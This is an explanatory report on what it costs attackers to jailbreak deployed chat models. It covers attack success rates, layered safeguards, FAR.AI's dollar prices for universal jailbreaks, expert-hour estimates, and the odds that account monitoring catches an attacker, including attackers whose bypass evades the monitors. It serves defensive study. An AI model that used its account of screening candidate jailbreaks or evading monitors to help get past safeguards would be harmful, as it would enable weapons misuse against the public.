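# Attacker costs and the defense of deployed chat models against misuse

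## What an attacker has to spend, and what defenders can make more expensive

A deployed chat model is a large language model that a company runs on its own servers and offers to users through a website, an app or a programming interface. Users send queries to the model but don't get a copy of it, so every attempt at misuse passes through machines the company controls, and usually through an account the company can close. Misuse here means getting the model's help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into computer networks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to answer requests its safeguards should block.

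Most tests of those safeguards check whether a harmful request can succeed at all. A cost-based threat model is used to estimate what an attacker must spend to succeed, and which attackers would still go ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar approach in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, where testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade a developer's safeguards, then use the estimate to model how far that effort deters real attackers.

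The costs discussed here fall on the attacker. "Cost" has a second meaning in AI security, where some attacks send wasteful queries to run up the provider's computing bill. Those attacks are a separate subject. The closest classical category is what Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called "unauthorized denial of use".

### The layers around the model

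| Layer | How it works | Attacker cost it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Queries and skilled time spent looking for a prompt that works |
| Classifiers | Separate AI systems read inputs, outputs or internal signals and block or flag harmful exchanges | Queries and skilled time again, since one prompt now has to get past several systems; each flag also adds risk |
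| Rate limits | A cap on how many queries an account may send in a given time | Queries: the attacker waits longer or opens more accounts |
| Account-level monitoring | Automated systems weigh the whole history of an account instead of one exchange | Accounts, and the risk of being caught |
| Human review | Staff read the exchanges that automated systems flag | The risk of being caught |
| Bans | The company closes the account | Replacement accounts |
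| Identity checks (KYC, "know your customer") | The user proves who they are before getting access | The price of each replacement account, and the risk of prosecution |

The first two rows make up per-prompt robustness, which is how well the model and its filters block a harmful request in a single exchange. The other rows matter only over many exchanges, and they depend heavily on one another. A limit of a hundred queries a day does little to stop someone who can open a second account for free. A ban costs the attacker the price of a new account, which is why Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* pairs bans with passport checks. Reviewers mostly see what the automated systems pass to them.

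Companies already combine the two kinds of layer. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. OpenAI linked the layers more directly in its model GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse more for users flagged as potentially high risk. An early attempt that gets a user flagged therefore makes later ones harder, an effect that a test of single prompts from an unflagged account would miss. Ahead of the launch, OpenAI also planned to limit initial access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

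These defenses also raise defenders' expenses and inconvenience honest users. Anthropic reported in a January 2026 post on its newer Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen exchanges for dangerous content, that the first generation had raised computing costs by 23.7%. Tighter filters also block harmless work. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, the range of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block anyway. It also chose to block penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems) until it had better ways of limiting access to known good actors. This is a fairly clear case of one layer of defense making up for another, because the filter has to treat professionals and criminals alike when a company can't tell who is asking.

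### Why a success rate needs a budget

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which it succeeds. Constitutional Classifiers cut that rate from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's tests. This is a large improvement, but you can't predict from the rate alone whether a particular attacker will get through.

If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ. Someone who gets ten tries before losing access has about a 1% chance. With 1,000 tries the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is 99.995%. The safeguard and the success rate per try are the same in all three cases.

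The same formula applies to layered defenses. Lohn (2026) works this out for network intrusions in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. If each of n independent defenses fails with probability p, a single attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. Three defenses that each fail one time in ten give an attempt the same 1-in-1,000 chance of success as in the example above. A fourth lowers it to 1 in 10,000, so the attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. Lohn finds more generally that adding defenses one at a time can offset exponential growth in the number of attacks.

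How much an attacker gains from repeated tries depends a lot on whether the tries are independent. Repeating an identical attack usually gains nothing because, as Lohn notes, defenses that hold against it once will typically hold again. An average success rate can also mislead. A rate of 1 in 1,000 might mean that every harmful request succeeds after about a thousand tries, or that one request in a thousand always succeeds and the rest never do. More tries help only in the first case.

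Multiplying failure rates also misleads when attackers learn, and this error should worry defenders more. Lohn also models an attacker who has to beat each defense only once. Against n defenses that each fail with probability p, the expected number of failed attempts is then n(1 − p)/p. For three defenses that each fail one time in ten, that is 27, compared with roughly a thousand for an attacker who starts over each time. So stacking filters adds much less protection than the multiplication implies if the attacker can find out which filter stopped an attempt and work on them one by one. Lohn's model is a simplification and is about computer networks, but this part of the arithmetic isn't specific to them.

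### Where the idea comes from

Security engineers have long compared the cost of a break-in with the attacker's means, a comparison they call "work factor". In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, whether a four-letter password is adequate depends on how fast the attacker can guess. The password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

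They also saw the principle's weakness. Many protection mechanisms have no list of keys to run through, so an attacker beats them by finding a mistake in the design, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Jailbreaks work this way, so the only way to learn their work factor is to have people try to find them. Another principle in the same paper, "compromise recording", is an early version of the idea behind account monitoring. It holds that a mechanism that reliably records a break-in can sometimes stand in for one that prevents it. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, where the thief gets the papers but can't hide the damage. They thought the idea was of limited use in computers, because a clever attacker could erase the traces. A chat provider is better placed because it keeps the logs on its own servers.

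The idea of including the risk of punishment in an attacker's calculation comes from economics. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treated crime as a choice that a person makes when its expected utility exceeds that of other uses of the same time and resources. That choice depends partly on the probability of conviction and the severity of the punishment. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the expected penalty unchanged but changes the spread of possible outcomes, so the two aren't interchangeable. Becker cited a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability, and showed that this would follow if offenders on balance like risk. This gives a chat provider a reason to care about how often it catches people, as well as what happens to the few it does catch.

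Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, built on Becker to price a software exploit. Their thief finds one flaw in a widely used product and robs one victim after another until someone notices the method and the manufacturer repairs the flaw. With equally attractive victims, the exploit is worth

(s × L − c × F) / d

where s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L the loot, c the chance of conviction, F the punishment in money terms, and d the chance that any one use exposes the exploit and leads to a repair. Suppose each theft succeeds half the time and yields $10,000, and the police never catch anyone. If one use in ten exposes the exploit, it is worth $50,000. If one in five does, it is worth $25,000. The defender has halved the value of the attack without blocking a single additional theft or convicting anybody.

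They also argue that an organization can be at risk even when breaking its systems would cost more than a thief could take from it, because the thief can spread the cost of finding the flaw across every organization that runs the same product.

If attackers have to cover their costs, many feasible attacks should never happen, and this seems to match the record. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from the observation that most internet users appear to escape harm each year despite poor security habits. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley later called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort" and separated scalable attacks, whose cost rises much more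 slowly than the number of victims, from all others.

Applying this argument to chat models requires caution. It is about attackers who want a profit, and Schechter and Smith set terrorists apart as likely to feel they have less to lose if caught. Costs also change, so an attack that was unprofitable in 2011 may be profitable now. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, summarizes a May 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues which argues that once language models make software flaws cheap to find and exploit, thousands of niche programs that weren't worth attacking become worthwhile targets.

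### The five parts of an attacker budget

An attacker budget is what an attacker can spend on misuse: queries, money, skilled time, accounts, and the risk of being caught that the attacker will tolerate. Some of these can be converted into dollars reasonably well, and others hardly at all.

Attackers can buy queries from the provider, and can buy more by paying more, up to the rate limits. The cost of an account depends almost entirely on what the provider asks for at sign-up.

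Skilled time is harder to buy, partly because it involves two kinds of expertise, which Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores separately: knowledge of the harmful subject and skill at getting language models to do things. An attacker may have only one of these. A skilled jailbreaker, for example, may be unable to tell a working exploit from one that only looks plausible. The scale lowers a jailbreak's score when only some of its outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out, because the attacker is then supplying judgment that the model was supposed to provide. An attacker can hire experts, but it takes time to find one who will do this sort of work, and the person hired is also a potential witness.

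Spending money does little to reduce an attacker's risk of prosecution. Where the attacker lives probably matters more: Schechter and Smith observe that a thief in a foreign jurisdiction may be difficult to catch and convict. The same risk is also worse for some people than for others. In Becker's account, a given prison sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside, so a salaried chemist risks losing more than an unemployed teenager with the same odds of arrest.

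Attackers can't easily convert one resource into another, so the scarcest one tends to set the limit. Herley gives an example from bank fraud. Stealing passwords is easy and scales well, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so the thief needs "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. Because each mule lasts for only one or two transactions, recruitment limits the fraud, and stealing more passwords adds almost nothing. Replacement accounts could likewise limit the misuse of chat models. If they do, a defender gains more from making accounts scarce than from making queries more expensive.

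### Search phase and use phase

An attacker first sends queries to find a working jailbreak (the search phase), then sends more to carry out the harmful task (the use phase). A published attack success rate usually doesn't describe either phase well, because it leaves out the failed attempts before the jailbreak worked and the queries sent afterwards.

The use phase can be long. In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic assumed that someone seeking help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. This is why the company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. An attacker who finds one can keep reusing it, whereas an attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to search for another when the next question comes up.

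Suppose a project needs answers to 40 questions. If finding a narrow jailbreak for each takes 200 queries, the total is 8,000 queries. A universal jailbreak might take 5,000 queries to find, 25 times as many as a narrow one, but each question then takes only one more, for a total of 5,040. Herley would call the universal jailbreak scalable, because each answer after the first takes almost no extra effort.

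The layers affect the two phases differently. Searching for a jailbreak produces many failed attempts, and a classifier may flag the account on any of them. Using one produces fewer failures, but it leaves a record of harmful exchanges, and the attacker has to keep access for as long as the project lasts. Someone who gets a jailbreak from another person skips most of the search phase, so Anthropic's severity scale gives full marks for discoverability to a technique that is already public and none to one that takes months of specialist work to find. For an attacker who starts with a public technique, nearly all the remaining difficulty is in the use phase, where Schechter and Smith's d, the chance that any one use gives the method away, determines how long it keeps working.

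## The price of finding a jailbreak in queries, dollars and expert hours

Finding a working jailbreak is easier to price than using it later, because testers can run the search themselves and count what they spend. The simplest measure is the expected cost per success, which is the average amount spent per harmful request divided by the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. If queries cost $2 per request and the attack succeeds on 10% of requests, each success costs $20 on average.

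You can also rate a defense by how much it raises the attacker's cost per success. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small open model to look for manipulation across a whole conversation. With this defense, the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. If attackers still spend the same amount per request, each success costs them about five times as much. That is an improvement, but it may not matter to someone who used to spend a few cents per success.

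An attack's success rate also depends on how many calls the attacker makes to the target model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, re-ran 11 published attacks with the same cap on calls. They chose calls as the unit because every attacker without a copy of the model has to make them, testers can count them, and providers limit them. With a cap of 5 calls per request, one attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests to a small Llama model and another on 43.5%. With a cap of 100, the second attack did better, succeeding on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5% for the first.

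Ranking the attacks by calls per success gives a different order again. Both attacks stop at the first success, and with the cap at 100, the first used an average of 16.2 calls per request and the second used 27.4. Dividing by the success rates gives about 18 calls per success for the first and 29 for the second, so the attack with the higher success rate also needed more calls per success. Against GPT-4o the gap was wider, at roughly 32 calls for the first and 118 for the second. But the first attack also needs another AI model to write its prompts and the second doesn't, so the ranking in dollars depends on what that model costs to run. The targets in these comparisons were older models, and the counts are probably too low for current ones.

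Researchers can also choose what counts as an attempt. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 models, attacks limited to a single message succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Some of that increase may just reflect the extra queries a conversation takes.

### How FAR.AI calculates a dollar price

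In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a much more detailed estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain.

The imagined attacker has a large pool of candidate jailbreaks and goes through them in random order. Each candidate first gets a cheap screen on 8 requests. If it works on at least half of them, the attacker extends the test to 103 samples to confirm that it is reliable, and stops at the first candidate that passes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, give the expected cost as

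cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

where c is the average price of a query, s the share of candidates that pass the screen, V the number of candidates in the pool, W the number expected to pass both tests, and R a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose a query costs $0.02 and 10% of candidates pass the screen. The attacker then uses 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 samples per candidate on average. If one candidate in 50 passes both tests, V / W is 50. With a redundancy factor of 2, the price is

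$0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35

An attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 samples on every candidate would pay $206. FAR.AI's own estimates show a similar difference, with an attacker paying roughly 5 to 11 times as much without screening.

The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. FAR.AI wanted a test that would accept a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% no more than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% at least 80% of the time. The normal-distribution values for those two requirements are 1.645 and 0.842, which gives

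[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103

The 0.10 is the gap between 75% and 85%. Because the formula squares this gap, detecting a smaller one requires a much larger sample. FAR.AI tried other gaps and got sample sizes from 21 to 441, with the cost rising roughly in proportion to the sample size. Real attackers may well be less careful, since someone with 40 questions can just ask them and see whether the model answers.

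To get W, FAR.AI multiplies each candidate's chance of passing the screen by its chance of passing the confirmation test, then adds up the results. It also gives unreliable candidates less weight before confirmation, though this hardly changes the price. A candidate with a success rate of 50% or less gets no weight, and one at 90% or more is treated as fully reliable.

The redundancy factor R accounts for candidates that are variations on one idea. FAR.AI splits each candidate into its components and measures how much each pair of candidates overlaps. For n equally good jailbreaks with an average overlap of r, R = 1 + (n − 1)r. Ten such jailbreaks give R = 1 if they have nothing in common and R = 10 if they are identical. The factor of 2 in the example would fit ten jailbreaks with an average overlap of about 11%.

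This factor is hard to justify as part of the attacker's cost. If 10 of 500 candidates work, an attacker who tries them in random order will find one after about 50 tries, whether the ten share one idea or use ten different ones. The factor makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool of candidates, which might not include the one idea that works. It is also useful to the defender, since one repair may fix ten near-identical weaknesses.

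### What FAR.AI found

FAR.AI built its candidate jailbreaks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, which allow more than 100 million combinations. It drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) assembled another 500. The requests covered five domains, with 72 in each. Half were technical questions with no stated harmful purpose, and half were plainly harmful. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first required candidates to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, then at least half of 24 others. It tested those that passed on all 72 and applied the 75% threshold.

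Timm and colleagues estimated these prices for the attacker who screens first:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

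Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break in the other four domains, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either in biology. Biological weapons are one of the two areas where developers have put the most work into safeguards, according to Timm and colleagues. The low costs elsewhere therefore probably reflect where companies put their effort more than what is technically possible. However, the other area is cyber, where breaking either model cost more than in the remaining three domains but still only a few hundred dollars.

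Experience greatly shortened the search. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 candidates, the counts were 385 and 231. An attacker with the red-teamer's knowledge would need one or two tries against Grok 4.5 instead of about 16. The costs in the table are for an attacker who has a good toolkit but doesn't know which parts of it work.

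Grading errors suggest that the finite prices are too high. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the responses that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the others. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the 75% bar. Such errors are unlikely to explain the zeros for the strongest models, because human reviewers ultimately found no successful jailbreaks in a random audit of 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

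FAR.AI also ran the models at high reasoning settings, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. An attacker who can choose a lower setting might need less effort or money. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 44.83 percentage points less often with reasoning switched on.

### Why some prices are lower and others are only bounds

FAR.AI also published much lower figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are simple averages of the money spent on the random search per universal jailbreak found. These averages imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 to find 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 to find 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a still lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, compared with $206 in the table. Both calculations assume cheap screening followed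 by a longer test, so much of the difference presumably comes from the correction for near-duplicates.

The announcement also says the $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain FAR.AI tested. This doesn't fit the technical report, which counts a jailbreak as universal if it meets the threshold in any one domain and lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 figure is an estimate for a case where no candidate worked. Nobody paid that amount or found a jailbreak at that price. W would be zero in this case and the formula would give an infinite cost, so FAR.AI sets W to about 3, using the rule of three. If the expected number of successes were 3, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. So after 1,000 random candidates without a success, you can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work.

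The bound therefore partly measures FAR.AI's own effort. If FAR.AI tested twice as many candidates and still found nothing, the bound would roughly double without any change to the model. The bound also can't rank the models that share it. Claude Fable 5 might be far harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or the other way round, and Grok 4.5's biology safeguards might be much weaker than either model's. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much. That is a little too strong, because the calculation sets a minimum for the average cost of a random search, and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first candidate.

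FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of breaking these models varies by more than a hundredfold. The ratio of $14,200 to $58 is about 245, but $58 is a simple average and $14,200 is a bound that includes more corrections. The table uses the same method throughout, and the gap between models there is still very large, with the bound between 24 and 139 times the finite prices. The ratio exceeds 100 only for Grok 4.5, in the chemical domain and in the radiological and nuclear domain.

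FAR.AI acknowledges that its prices assume an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they leave out the skilled time needed to build one. It recommends using them to compare models, not as absolute costs. The prices also cover only queries. The formula assumes that the attacker never loses an account, but FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts over the whole project, and a criminal who sent even a small fraction of that number might well be banned.

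The test's biggest omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompt in response to what the model does. FAR.AI left them out because each requires its own search against the live model, which was too expensive across so many candidates. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

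*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all of those that only disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive. The $14,200 bound for Claude Fable 5 therefore applies to the kind of attack that the model handles best.

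### Prices for newer models

The models in FAR.AI's table were current in July 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which also runs public red-teaming competitions, covers newer models. It measures the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help, not the cost of a universal jailbreak. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If every attempt had the same chance, a success on GPT-6.2 Astra would take on average about 71 attempts for chemical weapons and 34 for biological weapons, compared with 18 and 16 on Gemini 4 Neon.

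In Gray Swan's November competition, the hardest of 24 models to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, where 11.4% did. That is about 330 attempts per success compared with 9. These are averages, and results varied widely between people. Gray Swan reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 red-teamers, but only 1,179 of them, about one in four, had any success. The rest would have needed more attempts than they made.

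There are signs that developers can follow an easily jailbroken model with a more resistant one fairly quickly. The security vendor F5 ranks models by resistance to common attacks. In F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), published in August, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later ranking on F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 High in third place and Claude Fable 5.1 in seventh, about one point apart. A gap that small probably means little, and the scores don't measure the queries, money or expert time a jailbreak takes. But Grok's rise from the bottom fits FAR.AI's view that the missing defenses already exist and that companies only have to install them.

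### Expert hours

The other common measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This time includes adaptation, which FAR.AI's price leaves out, because a person learns from each refusal. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers needed about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gave the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to $1,400.

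The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the subject. Davies cited 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak, since differences in capability scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credited the gains in resistance to engineering investment. AISI had still found a jailbreak for every system it tested.

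AISI's 2026 results are in the same range of hours, even on models that FAR.AI couldn't break. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 through targeted red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology before releasing it in April, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI then needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. At the same assumed wage, those six hours would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's bound.

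The two results don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI's finding, AISI couldn't verify the final version, and FAR.AI ran its tests about two months after the release. The six-hour figure also excludes the years it takes to develop that skill, and government testers presumably don't have to worry about bans. Even so, it would be a mistake to read ">$14,200" as the minimum a skilled attacker would have to spend.

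AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected more red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

Anthropic's figures look very different, partly because they measure the effort spent looking for a universal jailbreak. In 2024, outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers without finding one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put a revised version online for anyone to attack, and participants found one universal jailbreak in roughly 3,700 hours. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the successor that Anthropic described in January 2026, and they found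 one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing before the launch of Claude Fable 5 also found no universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, but Anthropic disputed that it was a real one.

The rule of three also applies to hours of testing. If every hour were equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, finding none in 1,000 hours would mean, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. For the 2024 prototype, the same calculation gives a minimum average of about 1,000 hours.

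However, hours of testing aren't interchangeable. A total of 1,000 hours might be 500 people who gave up after two hours, or ten specialists who worked for a hundred hours each. AISI's six hours came from a team that does this for a living. Testers also make attempts at different rates. An average of almost two attempts a minute, as in the 198,000 attempts made over 1,700 hours, suggests that some testers used automation. A developer who wants to show that a model is hard to break would do better to publish how long its best few testers worked than the total for all testers.

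### What the attacker gets for the money

All these figures rest on the assumption that a successful jailbreak gives the attacker something useful. FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific, relevant and reasonably complete, but not whether it was correct. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability gained as well as by their scope and ease of use.

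Older research found that jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate, which gave defenders some comfort. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with easily checked answers, such as mathematics, and then jailbroke the models. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy by as much as 92%, while others reduced it much less.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter over a long project. Suppose an attacker needs 40 correct answers and can't tell good ones from bad. If the jailbroken model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 67%. An expert who can spot the mistakes can ask again, so the loss mainly hurts the attackers who most need the model's help.

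This protection seems to be disappearing. Timm and colleagues warn developers not to rely on it, citing a May 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as evidence that the loss goes away as models become more capable. The jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 fit this pattern. According to Penligent's summary, they stayed effective throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and the model appeared to do about as well on public tests of hacking skill with them as without them.

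## The chance of being caught over many queries

Most of the prices above leave out the chance that the company notices the attacker and closes the account. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that companies could rely mainly on catching attackers this way. They thought a company could keep catastrophic misuse under control even if its models stayed about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

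The argument has four premises: serious harm takes many queries, each query risks detection, a single detection ends the attacker's access, and access is hard to regain. The first is an empirical guess. Greenblatt and Shlegeris picture a small group of would-be bioterrorists who aren't top experts and keep getting stuck, so the group needs the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. They estimate that this would take at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands, more than the dozens Anthropic assumed in its ASL-3 report. The other three depend on how the company builds its service.

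### A separate service for biology

The plan starts with removing virology and synthetic biology from the training data, so that the ordinary model knows little about either. Users who need a model that knows biology apply for access to a separate endpoint with its own rules. They go through the passport check mentioned earlier and pay perhaps five times the normal price, to help fund the monitoring and discourage unnecessary use.

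The plan depends on an ensemble of AI monitors that look for bioterrorism and for attempts to jailbreak the model. The model also refuses questions about bioterrorism, but the plan depends little on those refusals. The monitors are deliberately varied, so some might read only the question, others only the answer, and others a paraphrase or a copy with random parts missing. Experts in biology then read the exchanges that the monitors rank as most suspicious, perhaps the top 1%. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the user permanently and refers the case to the FBI. An attempted jailbreak also brings a permanent ban, and possibly a lawsuit for breach of contract.

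To check the design, the company would bring in red teams that include biologists and language model specialists, and let them practice on a mock-up first. The endpoint passes if no team can send about 50 varied bioterrorism queries without a very high chance of being caught. This differs from measuring an attack success rate, because a team that gets answers to its first ten questions still fails if it loses its account on the eleventh.

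Companies now do some of this on their ordinary services. OpenAI has biology monitors on every product that uses its frontier models. The monitors block answers that look unsafe and start an automated review, which people take over when necessary. When reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately and may also ban their other accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. That total covers all kinds of violations, so it is a poor measure of how often the company catches dangerous users.

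### How small chances add up

Suppose each harmful query has probability p of getting the attacker banned, independently of the others. The earlier formula for repeated jailbreak attempts then also gives the chance of being caught within n queries:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each query independently has probability p of being caught, the attacker's chance of making n queries without being caught is (1 − p)ⁿ. Here the defender, rather than the attacker, needs to succeed only once.

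In Redwood Research's example, the company can afford to have people read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. Each harmful query from a competent attacker has only a 5% chance of falling in that 0.1%, but the attacker needs 100 of them. The chance that all 100 escape review is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. The same monitor would do badly in a test of single prompts, because it misses 95% of harmful queries.

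| Chance of detection per query | 1 query | 10 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% | >99.9% |

One worry is that many people might try. If 200 attackers each face a 99.4% chance of being caught, about one still gets through on average, and the chance that at least one does is roughly 70%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris reply that the company would notice the others and could react. They suggest that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models, the company should either shut the endpoint or make the monitoring much more reliable, for example by paying for more human review.

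The rule works very well if attackers come one after another and each investigation opens right away. By the fourth catch, the expected number of attackers who have got through is about 0.02. The rule works much less well if all 200 start in the same month.

The rule counts investigations, so it also depends on somebody telling the FBI. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons and make poisons since the summer of 2025. Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. Most of these users probably weren't serious attackers, but an investigation is meant to find out which ones were. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed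 Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

OpenAI referred users to the police more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it isn't clear whether any of the referrals involved biology.

### When some attackers have a bypass

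The 99.4% figure assumes that every query carries the same risk of detection, whatever happened to the earlier ones. This is doubtful. If an attacker's first ten harmful queries pass unnoticed, the attacker has likely found something the monitors don't recognize, so the eleventh will probably pass too.

Suppose half of attackers face a 5% chance of detection per query, while the other half have a bypass that cuts it to 0.1%. Putting the average, 2.55%, into the formula with 100 queries gives a catch rate of 92%. The company actually catches 99.4% of the first half and 9.5% of the second, or about 54% overall. When the risk varies between attackers, using the average always overstates the share caught, because the chance of escaping detection over n queries, (1 − p)ⁿ, is a convex function of p.

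The rule about FBI investigations becomes much less effective. By the fourth catch, about three attackers would already have got through, compared with 0.02 before.

On these numbers, a company would probably gain more by improving its detection of attackers with a bypass than of those it already catches. Doubling the detection rate for the attackers it already catches, from 5% to 10%, raises the overall share caught by less than half a percentage point. Raising the rate for attackers with a bypass from 0.1% to 1% increases the overall share from 54% to 81%.

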